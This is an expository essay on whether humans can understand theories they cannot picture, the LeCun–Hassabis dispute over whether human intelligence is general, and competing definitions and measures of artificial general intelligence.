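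*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) uses the example of the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Sliding a square in a direction at right angles to all its sides makes a cube, and sliding a cube in a fourth direction, at right angles to the other three, makes a tesseract. The cube has 8 corners where it starts and 8 where it stops, so the tesseract has 16. It has 32 edges: 12 from the cube's first position, 12 from its last, and 8 traced out by the moving corners. If every edge has length 1, the distance between opposite corners is √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2. Most people can follow this reasoning, although nobody can picture a tesseract as they picture a cube.

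General relativity is similar. Physicists can't picture curved four-dimensional spacetime as easily as a falling apple, but they can calculate its effects. Because of relativity, clocks on navigation satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second a day on clocks on the ground. Light travels about 11 kilometres in that time, so without a correction the satellites would soon be useless for finding a street. Physicists can also explain why the clocks run at different rates and calculate the difference for another orbit. That meets the standard of mastery used for Aristotle, which was to solve unfamiliar problems.

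Quantum mechanics is a harder case. Suppose a half-silvered mirror sends particles of light along two routes, and a second such mirror brings the routes together in front of two detectors. If you block one route, each detector registers a quarter of the particles. If you open both routes, with the right settings, one detector registers all the particles and the other none, although one would expect each to register half. Opening the second route has stopped particles from reaching a detector that they reached when only one route was open.

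To predict this, physicists give each route an amplitude, a number that can be negative, then add the amplitudes and square the total. At one detector the amplitudes are ½ and ½, so the probability is (½ + ½)² = 1. At the other they are ½ and −½, so it is (½ − ½)² = 0. With one route blocked, the probability at either detector is (½)² = ¼. A student who has learned this rule can easily use it to predict new cases. But physicists don't agree on what the amplitudes are or what a particle does on the way, and the physicist Richard Feynman said that nobody understands quantum mechanics.

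Boudry and colleagues think that intuition improves with practice even in quantum mechanics. Experienced physicists can often tell that an answer is wrong before they can say why. Their knowledge of ordinary waves helps them make sense of some of the theory's strange features, such as the uncertainty principle. They may never understand the theory completely, but they understand it far better than a clerk who follows rules without knowing what they are for.

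People can understand a theory they can't picture if they can explain its results and extend them to new situations. Physicists can do both with relativity. They can also extend the results of quantum mechanics to new situations, but they still dispute what would count as explaining those results. Intuitive comfort is a poor test of understanding, because it would mean that Aristotle, whose account of falling bodies was intuitive but wrong, understood them better than most physicists understand light.

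### Pencils, instruments and other people

Dennett agreed that unaided human brains would have narrow limits. He thought we couldn't even grasp long division without pencil and paper. Boudry and colleagues argue that people who believe in closure keep underestimating such aids. Instruments turn ultraviolet light and X-rays into something we can see, and mathematics lets us reason about a climate that nobody could model in their head. Vlerick quotes McGinn's remark that humans should not even attempt to fly, and replies that we fly in aeroplanes.

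People also extend one another's minds. In 2015 two teams at the CERN laboratory published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, in a paper with more than 5,000 authors. No author had mastered every part of the detectors and the analysis.

Boudry and colleagues point out that people can combine such aids in endless ways, and that nobody can know what aids they will have in future. If there is a limit, they expect it to feel more like sinking into a swamp than hitting a wall, with each step taking more effort but none being impossible. They conclude that anyone who calls a question closed to humans should show that no possible combination of aids could bring us closer to an answer.

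That is a good reply to McGinn, who claims certainty about one particular question. As a general rule it is too demanding, because nobody could examine every possible aid, including those that don't exist yet. The past aids we know about are also the ones that worked. An X-ray picture works because it turns something invisible into a pattern that people can see and understand, but some truths may have no such translation. Boudry and colleagues concede that they can't rule this out.

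When 5,000 people collaborate and each understands a part, Boudry and colleagues say that the group understands the whole. One could also say that the whole is already beyond any single human, even though humans produced it. Aristotle could not grasp a theory that only a group could understand, even if humanity could.

### Unimaginable to Aristotle

Predictions of closure would have failed for relativity. Boudry imagines alien anthropologists who visit the Earth 40,000 years ago. They find people with no writing or mathematics, whose brains evolved for middle-sized objects in weak gravity, and report that humans will never understand curved spacetime. They describe the brains correctly but underestimate what people with those brains could learn. Vlerick similarly argues that Aristotle could not have conceived of the tools that led to relativity. By the same reasoning, we can't tell what tools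 our descendants will have.

Philosophers have made such mistakes. Vlerick reads Immanuel Kant as arguing in the eighteenth century that people can only conceive of space and time as independent and absolute, which would have made relativity unthinkable. John Locke thought that people could never attain the true science of matter or understand the link between mind and body. McGinn admits that Locke seems to have been wrong about matter, but thinks he was right about the mind.

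All this weakens any argument that nobody will ever understand an answer because nobody can imagine one now. In ancient Athens, the same argument would have ruled out humans ever understanding relativity. McGinn might reply that the Athenians had never tried to understand curved spacetime, while philosophers have struggled with consciousness for centuries. But long failure isn't strong evidence that a question is beyond us either. Greek philosophers were arguing about whether matter consists of atoms before Aristotle was born, and scientists settled the question only in the early twentieth century.

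Still, relativity is only one domain, chosen because people had already mastered it, and others may be beyond human understanding. A fairer test would be to list the questions that seem hopeless today and check in a few centuries how many of them people have answered.

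## Is human intelligence general, or specialised in ways humans cannot see?

McGinn thinks people can't grasp the answer to one particular question. The computer scientist Yann LeCun makes the broader claim that people can solve only a tiny fraction of all problems, and consider themselves general because they can't imagine the rest. If he is right, Aristotle could still have learned relativity, but that would be weaker evidence of the human mind's breadth than it seems.

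### What LeCun and Hassabis said

The Decoder quotes LeCun as saying that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" in *EP20* (2025), the 15 December episode of the podcast The Information Bottleneck. He said people use the term for human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised. Many animals are better than we are at some tasks, and computers easily beat us at chess. Sullivan (2025), in *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*, quotes his explanation that we overlook this because "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but there are many that we can't imagine.

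Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He wrote that brains "are in fact extremely general". He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. But he argued that, in theory, a general system could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks the brain comes close to this. He also found it "amazing that humans could have invented chess in the first place", along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk posted that Hassabis was right.

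LeCun replied that the disagreement was mostly about vocabulary. He accepted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper is Turing-complete, but argued that this person would be hopelessly inefficient at most problems. He therefore considered the mind specialised when time and memory are limited, as they are in a game of chess.

LeCun has a point that the disagreement is about vocabulary, since both men think a learner with limited resources has to specialise and neither thinks people can do everything. Hassabis's remark about chess and aircraft is more relevant than his appeal to unlimited memory, because people invented both with ordinary brains in ordinary lifetimes.

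### Is Magnus Carlsen any good at chess?

LeCun said on the podcast that "we suck" at chess, and he blamed our slow search and small memory. A typical position allows about 35 legal moves, so checking every line of play for three moves by each side means examining 35⁶ positions, or about 1.8 billion. Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million a second, would have needed about nine seconds, while a person examining one a second would need 58 years. Good players instead recognise familiar patterns and look closely at a few promising moves.

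In February 2026 LeCun and three colleagues took the example further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, isn't actually good at chess. The best programs are far stronger, and writing one that beats him is no longer particularly difficult. In their view, he seems good only because other people are worse.

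That shows how well people play, whereas generality is about how many domains they can learn. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but couldn't play draughts, while a six-year-old can learn both games. A general learner still has to reach some standard of performance, since one that never got past the beginner's stage in anything would hardly count as general. But the standard for Aristotle was to solve unfamiliar problems in relativity, and he could meet it without being the best possible physicist.

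Chess programs are also a human achievement, since people who can't search a billion positions built machines that can. *If Anyone Builds It* makes the same point about flying and diving. A peregrine falcon dives through the air at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale swims miles below the surface, but neither could survive doing what the other does. Humans have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in vehicles they designed.

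People can learn new chess ideas from machines. Lisa Schut and colleagues, including Hassabis, extracted ideas from DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero that were missing from human games, and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four then got better at finding the program's moves in similar positions. Four players is a very small sample, but the result suggests that some of the chess ideas people miss are easier for them to learn than to discover.

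Hassabis's reply has a weakness too. People invented chess, so it suits people. Nobody would have kept playing a game whose rules were too complicated to remember. A list of human inventions is therefore a biased sample of domains. Relativity is better evidence because nobody designed gravity to be learnable, although physicists do tend to work on the parts of nature where they are making progress.

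### Counting what a brain could compute

In his reply to Hassabis, LeCun also offered a calculation about vision. The optic nerve of one eye has about a million fibres. If each is either active or silent at any moment, a visual task such as spotting a cat is a function that assigns yes or no to every possible pattern of activity.

Two fibres have four patterns: both silent, only the first active, only the second active, and both active. A function assigns yes or no to each pattern, so there are 2⁴ = 16 functions. In general, n fibres have 2ⁿ patterns and 2^(2ⁿ) functions. A million fibres have 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with about 301,030 digits, and the number of functions is 2 raised to the number of patterns.

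The next step is to count brains. LeCun assumes that a brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and that 32 bits are enough to describe each one. A full description of a brain then takes 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so there are at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different brains. Learning doesn't get round this limit, because a brain that has learned something is still one of these brains. If each brain computes one function, the share of all functions that some brain could compute is at most

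2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) / 2^(2^1,000,000),

which is practically zero. In an older interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, he drew the conclusion from a similar count that "we are ridiculously specialized".

The arithmetic is right, and even with only 52 fibres there would be more possible functions than possible brains, since 2⁵² is about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. But every physical machine fails this test. A computer that could store one bit in each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe would run out of memory at 266 fibres, which is fewer than the number of pixels in a 17-by-17 black-and-white picture.

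The count therefore can't show that humans are specialised compared with anything else. Where it distinguishes between machines, it ranks them by memory. LeCun's 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits are 400 terabytes, which would fit on twenty large hard disks. Those disks would have as many possible states as the brain in his estimate, but they can't learn anything.

Nearly all the functions in the count are also patternless. Ten fibres, for example, have 1,024 patterns, so one can write any function of them as a list of 1,024 yeses and noes, which takes 1,024 bits. A description that saves more than ten bits can be at most 1,013 bits long. There are fewer than 2^1,014 such descriptions for 2^1,024 functions, so fewer than one function in a thousand has one. Almost all the others have no description much shorter than the full list. They have no underlying rule to discover or explain, so the only way to learn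 them is to memorise the answers. With a million fibres, the list would have far more entries than the universe has atoms, so no being could learn it, however intelligent.

The blog post *General Intelligence Is Not an Illusion* (2025) similarly objects that LeCun proves his point only by counting "all possible problems across all possible universes". Like Hassabis, it distinguishes universality from generality. Counting every possible problem is a sound argument that human intelligence is not universal, but Hassabis had not claimed that it was.

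### Could there be patterns that only we miss?

LeCun might answer that things can look patternless to us and still have a pattern. In the older interview, he uses a gas as his example. We can measure its pressure, volume and temperature, but a full description would give the position and momentum of every molecule. We call the energy in that unknown motion heat. LeCun thinks the molecules might be moving in some highly structured way that we are "just not wired to perceive".

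Gases could have an order that humans cannot see, but physicists have some evidence against a strong one. The statistical theory of gases assumes that molecules move in a disordered way, and it predicts gas behaviour very accurately. A strong hidden order would probably have caused errors in those predictions. People also discovered molecules without being able to see them, and can estimate how much they don't know about a gas, so their blindness is much less complete than LeCun suggests.

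An encrypted letter is a better example of a hidden pattern. Well-encrypted text looks like random noise, though anyone with the key can turn it back into sentences. The pattern is real and has a short description, but people can't find it without the key and, as far as anyone knows, neither can machines. To show that humans in particular are specialised, we would need a pattern that some other learner can find but people can't, even after someone tries to teach them.

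LeCun's scrambled-pixels example comes closer to this. He imagines cutting an infant's optic nerve and reconnecting the fibres in a random order that stays the same for life. The brain would receive the same signals as before, but in the wrong places. LeCun says the child would never learn to see as well as other people do. Cells in the visual part of the brain connect mostly to nearby cells, which works well because neighbouring points in a scene usually belong to the same object. After the operation, signals from neighbouring points would arrive far apart, in cells with no connection to one another.

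This prediction is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a child, and the nearest experiments leave it open. In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported redirecting nerve fibres from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles sound, and that the ferrets could see with it, though less sharply. So brain tissue can adapt to a different sense. But the surgeons had not shuffled the fibres, and the new connections preserved much of the layout of the scene.

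If LeCun is right, human vision has a strong inductive bias, because it treats neighbouring signals as related before any learning. But the child could grow up to understand what was wrong with her eyes. If two fibres are usually active together, they probably come from neighbouring points, so someone who compared all the fibres could work out the original layout. In 2007 Nicolas Le Roux, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues used this idea to recover the arrangement of the pixels in scrambled images. A million fibres make about 500 billion pairs, so the comparison would need a computer. The child's visual system would fail to learn the layout, but people could discover it by reasoning and correct the problem.

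She would need other people and a machine for this, as Einstein needed Grossmann and a library. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* accepts that humans with computers or in organisations are closer to being generally intelligent than individuals are. It adds that these combinations have their own blind spots, and asks whether this is because intelligence is very hard to make general.

### No free lunch

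Goldfeder and colleagues also cite a mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It is about searching for good solutions. Imagine a finite row of boxes, each containing a number. A search method opens m different boxes, one after another, and may use what it has already found to decide which to open next. Let f be one way of filling the boxes, and let d be a particular sequence of m numbers. For any two methods a and b, any m and any d,

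Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where P is the probability that the method finds the sequence d, and the sum runs over every possible way f of filling the boxes from a finite set of numbers. If all fillings are equally likely, no method finds large numbers sooner than any other on average. A method that always opens the boxes from left to right does as well as the cleverest one.

Wolpert had already published a version for learning in 1996. Suppose a learner sees the correct answers for some cases and has to predict the others. Its expected error on the unseen cases, averaged with equal weight over every possible function from cases to answers, is the same whatever method it uses.

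A lamp with two switches shows why. Each switch can be up or down, so there are four settings. The lamp can be on or off in each, so there are 16 possible wirings. A learner sees the lamp in three settings and must predict whether it will be on in the fourth, when both switches are up. Whatever the learner has seen, exactly two wirings fit, one with the lamp on in the fourth setting and one with it off. The prediction is right for only one of them, so every learner is right for 8 of the 16 wirings.

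Now suppose that the lamp depends on at most one switch. Six wirings fit this condition: always on, always off, and two for each switch, depending on whether up means on or off. The table compares three learners. The first predicts whatever the lamp did in most of the three settings it saw, the second predicts the opposite, and the third assumes that at most one switch matters.

| Learner | Right on the 6 simple wirings | Right on the other 10 | Right on all 16 |
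| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the majority | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Goes against the majority | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Assumes at most one switch matters | 6 | 2 | 8 |

The third learner's assumption is an inductive bias. With it, the learner always predicts correctly in a world of simple wirings, but does worse than a coin flip in a world of the other ten. For example, if a lamp lights only when both switches are up, the learner sees the lamp stay off in the other three settings and wrongly concludes that it never lights.

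No learner can beat chance on average if all worlds are equally likely, and a learner has to make assumptions to do better than chance in some of them. LeCun and Hassabis agree on this. But we have no reason to think all worlds are equally likely. In ours, neighbouring points tend to look alike, similar causes tend to have similar effects, and the same laws seem to hold in Athens and on the Moon. A learner whose assumptions match these regularities can do well in many domains.

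The theorem doesn't establish how narrow a useful bias has to be. The assumption that neighbouring signals belong together helps mainly with vision, whereas a preference for simple rules that hold everywhere helps with plumbing, medicine and physics. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a learner with a fixed amount of energy would have almost none for each task if it had to cover infinitely many. That would follow if every task needed a separate share, but a child who learns to multiply can use the skill both in a shop and in a physics lesson. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but warn that it can worsen performance when they compete.

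### Did evolution prepare us for relativity?

Goldfeder and colleagues argue, in the first of five positions they defend, that human intelligence "is not general in any meaningful way". They examine two reasons people give for calling it general. One is that an average educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, from medicine to plumbing. They consider both reasons circular, because people who give them define generality by what humans can do and then hold up humans as the model of it.

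They prefer to say that humans are extremely good at adapting "within the range of tasks that we evolved to address". As evidence they cite Moravec's paradox, that people find walking easy and chess hard, while for computers it is the other way round. They also point out that humans can't echolocate like bats. (Some blind people do learn to find obstacles by clicking their tongues and listening to the echo, though much less precisely than a bat.)

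Moravec's paradox is good evidence that our abilities are uneven. Evolution had a very long time to improve walking and none to improve algebra. But uneven abilities can still be broad, and relativity seems well outside the tasks that evolution prepared us for. Goldfeder and colleagues don't discuss relativity, but they could answer in two ways.

One possibility is that relativity is less foreign than it looks. If Pinker is right, people build abstract physics out of older ideas about objects, paths and forces, so evolution prepared us for it indirectly. But then the range of tasks we evolved to address includes whatever people can reach by combining and extending those ideas. Nobody could have specified that range in advance, and any new success would count as part of it. The claim that human intelligence is specialised for those tasks would then be circular too, since it would define them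 by what humans can do.

They could also say that people are bad at relativity, just as they are bad at chess. Most of the graduate students who answered the volcano question got it wrong, and no one can work out by hand what happens when two black holes collide, though computers have been able to simulate it since 2005. On this view, Pauli was good at relativity only by human standards, as Carlsen is at chess. But the researchers who program these simulations know which equations to solve and can explain what the results mean. Pauli understood the theory well enough to find new consequences of it and to criticise its rivals. Even if a better physicist is possible, he had adapted to a domain that none of his ancestors had faced.

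Relativity is therefore a counterexample to the claim that human adaptation always stays within what evolution prepared. It doesn't refute the weaker claim, which Goldfeder and colleagues also make, that there are many tasks people can't learn to do at a high level. They write that humans can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", and most people who call human intelligence general mean little more than that.

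LeCun also values something close to this in intelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that LeCun looks for intelligence in solving new problems without prior training, and that he cites a saying based on the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know."

### More general than a mouse

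On the companion site to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take a position between LeCun's and Hassabis's. They agree with LeCun that human intelligence isn't universal, but they think it is immensely more general than Deep Blue's. They treat generality as a matter of degree, and consider one mind more general than another if it can predict and steer events in a wider range of environments.

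Their example is the progress from Deep Blue to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players of Go. Programs that searched for moves like Deep Blue also played draughts and Othello well, but programmers had to tell them what to look for in a position in each game. Later versions of AlphaGo learned this for themselves, broke records in chess and also learned to play Atari video games. None of these programs could do an everyday task such as fetching milk from a shop, but the newer methods were more general than the old ones. The learning method was general, but the versions that mastered several games trained on each one separately, and a copy trained on chess still couldn't play Go. The argument about Aristotle relies on the same distinction, because it concerns what an infant could learn rather than what the grown man knew.

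It is easy to say which of two learners is more general when one can learn everything the other can and more. People and mice nearly fit this description, since both can learn mazes and only people can learn music and relativity, but a mouse can also learn to follow smells that people can't detect. When each learner can do things the other can't, comparing them requires deciding how much each domain counts. LeCun's calculation counts every function equally, so the patternless ones dominate the result because there are so many of them. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure that avoids this problem by giving simple environments more weight than complicated ones, but nobody can calculate it exactly.

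It makes little sense to ask what percentage of all problems people can solve without an agreed way to count domains. But we can still say that people are more general than mice, and that a brain that can learn both relativity and hunting is more general than one that can learn only hunting. LeCun could accept both comparisons and still be right that some learnable patterns escape us. Counting functions can't identify those patterns, though. They would have to be discovered one at a time, as happened in chess when a program found new ideas before people did.

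## Should human generality define artificial general intelligence?

Anyone who defines artificial general intelligence also has to decide which domains count, and money can depend on the answer. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI revised a contract under which some of Microsoft's rights last until OpenAI reaches AGI, and agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any claim that it had done so. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* raises the question of how the panel would decide.

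Definitions of AGI differ mainly on whether a system must already be able to do certain tasks or only be able to learn them, and on which tasks count. These may be the tasks humans can do, the tasks people get paid for, or any task a computer could pose. Goldfeder and colleagues, who deny that human intelligence is general, sort the definitions in much the same way.

### Every computable environment

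The widest definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew on what psychologists' definitions have in common and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, and an environment responds to it with observations and rewards. In one example, an agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if it is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always "one". But if each coin lands heads nine times in ten, guessing "one" wins only 18 per cent of the rounds, while an agent that notices the bias and switches to "two" wins 81 per cent.

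Legg and Hutter combine an agent's results in all environments into one score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale where the total never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Simple environments dominate the score because the weight shrinks as this program gets longer, from about one in a thousand at 10 bits to about one in a million at 20 bits.

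They justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, because they take the kth number to be 2k. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next. Only 10 is marked correct on intelligence tests, so the tests also reward a preference for simplicity.

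*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the aim of measuring decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights on the environments also depend on the programming language, since a program short in one language may be long in another. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) acknowledges that one can only approach the exact score through longer and longer computations, which makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test.

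Goldfeder and colleagues raise two unconvincing objections to the definition. They call it infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment, but the formula gives a score and doesn't require a perfect one. They also think it values ability over adaptability. But it rewards learning, because the agent enters each environment without knowing how it works, as in the coin game.

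### How much experience a skill takes

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula averages the quantity

GD / (P + E)

over a range of tasks. GD is the generalisation difficulty, or how far a task goes beyond what the system has met before. P is the relevant knowledge it started with, and E is the relevant experience it has had since. A system scores higher if it reaches the same skill with less of either. Chollet wants to compare machines with people, although he thinks human intelligence is general only in a limited sense.

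Suppose that two systems both score 80 per cent in a physics examination. Engineers trained one on 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by early adolescence, and the other on 10 trillion. If only performance matters, the two are equal. On Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, because it reached the same score with a hundred-thousandth of the text. (The gap in relevant experience would be smaller, since much of the larger collection would be repetitive or have nothing to do with physics.)

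The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, who think AGI has already arrived, don't accept that slow learning means less intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* includes their argument that a chess master who took ten years to reach some level is as good as one who took one. The two are equally good at chess, but the faster learner would probably get good at a new game sooner.

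In judging whether a system has general intelligence, what it needs to learn a new domain matters more than how much it has already read. Pauli's survey of relativity covered almost 400 publications. If they averaged 10,000 words, he had about four million words to learn from. A machine that could master a new theory from that much text would be an impressive learner, even if it had first trained on trillions of words about other things. Pauli also had a head start from evolution and school, and nobody knows how to convert that into an amount of text.

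### Percentiles, paid work and school subjects

Other definitions emphasise what a system can already do. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, rate systems by depth and breadth. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains these as performance on particular tasks and generality across tasks. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "expert" one does as well as the top tenth. To count as competent AGI, a system has to reach the competent level in most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT one level lower, as "emerging" AGI.

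OpenAI's charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends on what the economy values. Very few people earn a living from relativity, so a system could meet the definition without being able to learn the theory. Work also tends to lose value once machines do it cheaply, so the work that counts toward the definition would change as machines improved.

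*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a ...". It draws on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of intelligence testing. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrower ones. The paper adapts human tests to measure ten broad abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score. An AI that scores 100 per cent counts as AGI.

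| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

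Newer models have overtaken both. The zero for storing memories is especially relevant to Aristotle. The tests of this ability include recalling a story from the day before and applying a procedure learned earlier in the week. In 1953 a surgeon removed part of the brain of Henry Molaison, an American with epilepsy. Molaison could then form almost no lasting memories of facts and events, although his IQ remained above average. Losing that ability lowers the score on this scale by at most 10 points out of 100. But Molaison could not have learned relativity after the operation, because he would have forgotten each lesson before the next.

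### Why compare machines with people?

Hassabis defines AGI as a system that can do almost any cognitive task that humans can do. He has long argued that the human brain is the only evidence we have that general intelligence is possible. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise call humans the only existing example of it.

A human benchmark also has practical advantages. Psychologists have spent a century developing tests for people and know how the population scores on them. Among several definitions of AGI, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) rates comparison with a well-educated adult highly for both reasons. People also mostly want to know how machines compare with them. For example, a translator worried about her job has little use for a machine's average reward across all computable environments.

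But an existence proof shows only that something is possible, not which features of the example are necessary. For example, someone who had seen only sundials might wrongly conclude that every clock needs sunlight.

### Which people?

Most adults have not mastered relativity, Pauli mastered it before he was twenty-one, and humanity discovered it. A machine that learned the theory from textbooks would therefore be above human level if "human" means an average person, at human level if it means an expert, and below human level if it means a civilisation. No individual has ever met the standard of matching the best expert in every field. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning because people differ so much in ability, culture, education and access to tools.

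Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem by specifying a well-educated adult and excluding the combined knowledge of all such adults. But their standard depends on a particular education. One of their sample questions asks for the net force on a 2-kilogram object that moves at a constant 3 metres per second. The answer is zero. Aristotle, who thought that a moving body needs something to keep it moving, would almost certainly have got this wrong at fifty. He would also have known nothing about calculus or the Congress of Vienna. His low marks would correctly show that he lacked a modern education, but they would be little evidence of what he could have learned.

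For language models, the bias goes the other way. Engineers train them on far more text than anyone could read, so they do well on knowledge questions, but those scores are weak evidence of how well they would learn something new.

### One score for uneven abilities

Even with an agreed human standard, someone has to decide how to combine the results. GPT-5 gets 36 of the 40 points (90 per cent) for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, but only 21 of the 60 points (35 per cent) for the other six abilities. The system could be called nearly general or rather narrow, depending on whether academic work is given more weight than memory and perception.

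The overall score also depends on how the ten scores are averaged. As *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, so strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. With a geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, GPT-5's overall score would be zero because one of its scores is zero. That is too harsh on a system that can do so much else, but the arithmetic mean is too generous if all long-term learning requires the missing ability.

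In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel argue that any single score will be arbitrary in this way. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Since there are countless goals and no natural way to weigh them, they don't think intelligence fits on one scale. They also call the human standard unprincipled, because apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and could just as well be the standard.

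Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. An image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. Such errors don't prove that the system understands nothing, although critics often treat them as proof. Researchers have found that some classifiers respond consistently to real features of an image that people can't see. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. Similarly, a high IQ score may go with broader abilities in people, but it is poor evidence that a machine has them.

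This is a good argument against ranking all minds from lowest to highest, but it still allows some comparisons, such as the one between people and mice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that chess programs are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

Majumdar reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. He defines a system's generality as

G = E[Π(τ, A; B)],

where A is the system, Π is how well it performs task τ with resources B, such as time and memory, and E is the average over tasks drawn from some distribution. If the distribution is missing, there is nothing to average. He concludes that claims of AGI that don't specify one are undefined rather than false. This is like speed, which also has no value until one says relative to what. A train's speed is real all the same, and so is the breadth of a mind relative to a stated range of tasks.

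He also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution of tasks can make a system no longer count as AGI. If only a few tasks change, this can happen only to a system close to the threshold. When performance is scored from 0 to 100 and one task in a hundred is replaced, for example, the average can fall by at most one point. A slight change to every task, such as a new wording, can lower the average much more, and a good test should check for that.

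### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the term AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which they define as intelligence that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They describe the definition as close to Chollet's, except that they object to the word "general" and to using humans as the benchmark.

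They require a definition of AI's goal to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, but SAI only partly meets these criteria. It is more feasible than mastering everything at once, because the system only has to learn a task when somebody needs it. But "any task humans can do" is still an enormous range. They write that the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry. Yet a system that met their definition would have to be able to learn either task, perhaps in separate copies, so the specialists would all come from one very general learner.

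They fault human-centred definitions for calling human abilities general. SAI avoids that inconsistency by leaving out the word "general", but half of its definition still refers to what humans can do. Many people would call a system generally intelligent if it could learn to do everything humans can do and more.

The SAI definition does worst on assessability. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "useful" undefined, so nobody can say which tasks outside the human range count. They complain that OpenAI's definition would require testing on an ever-growing set of tasks, but an average learning speed also depends on which tasks are included. Speed is ambiguous too, because a system may learn faster by running on more computers or by already knowing most of the subject, as a physics graduate learns relativity faster than a historian. Unlike Chollet's formula, the SAI metric doesn't correct for prior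 knowledge and experience. It also needs a standard of success, since a person can learn chess in an afternoon and still play badly.

### The claim that AGI has arrived

In a February 2026 Comment in *Nature*, Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, they argue that general intelligence requires breadth across domains and depth within them, but not perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability. Their reasons are that no individual person is perfect or masters every task, and that the other two criteria are irrelevant. They conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

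Chen and colleagues divide the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In 2025, other researchers at the university found that people who chatted with GPT-4.5 judged it to be human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they judged real humans to be. The next tier is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that it would be unfair to demand the third because hardly anyone reaches it.

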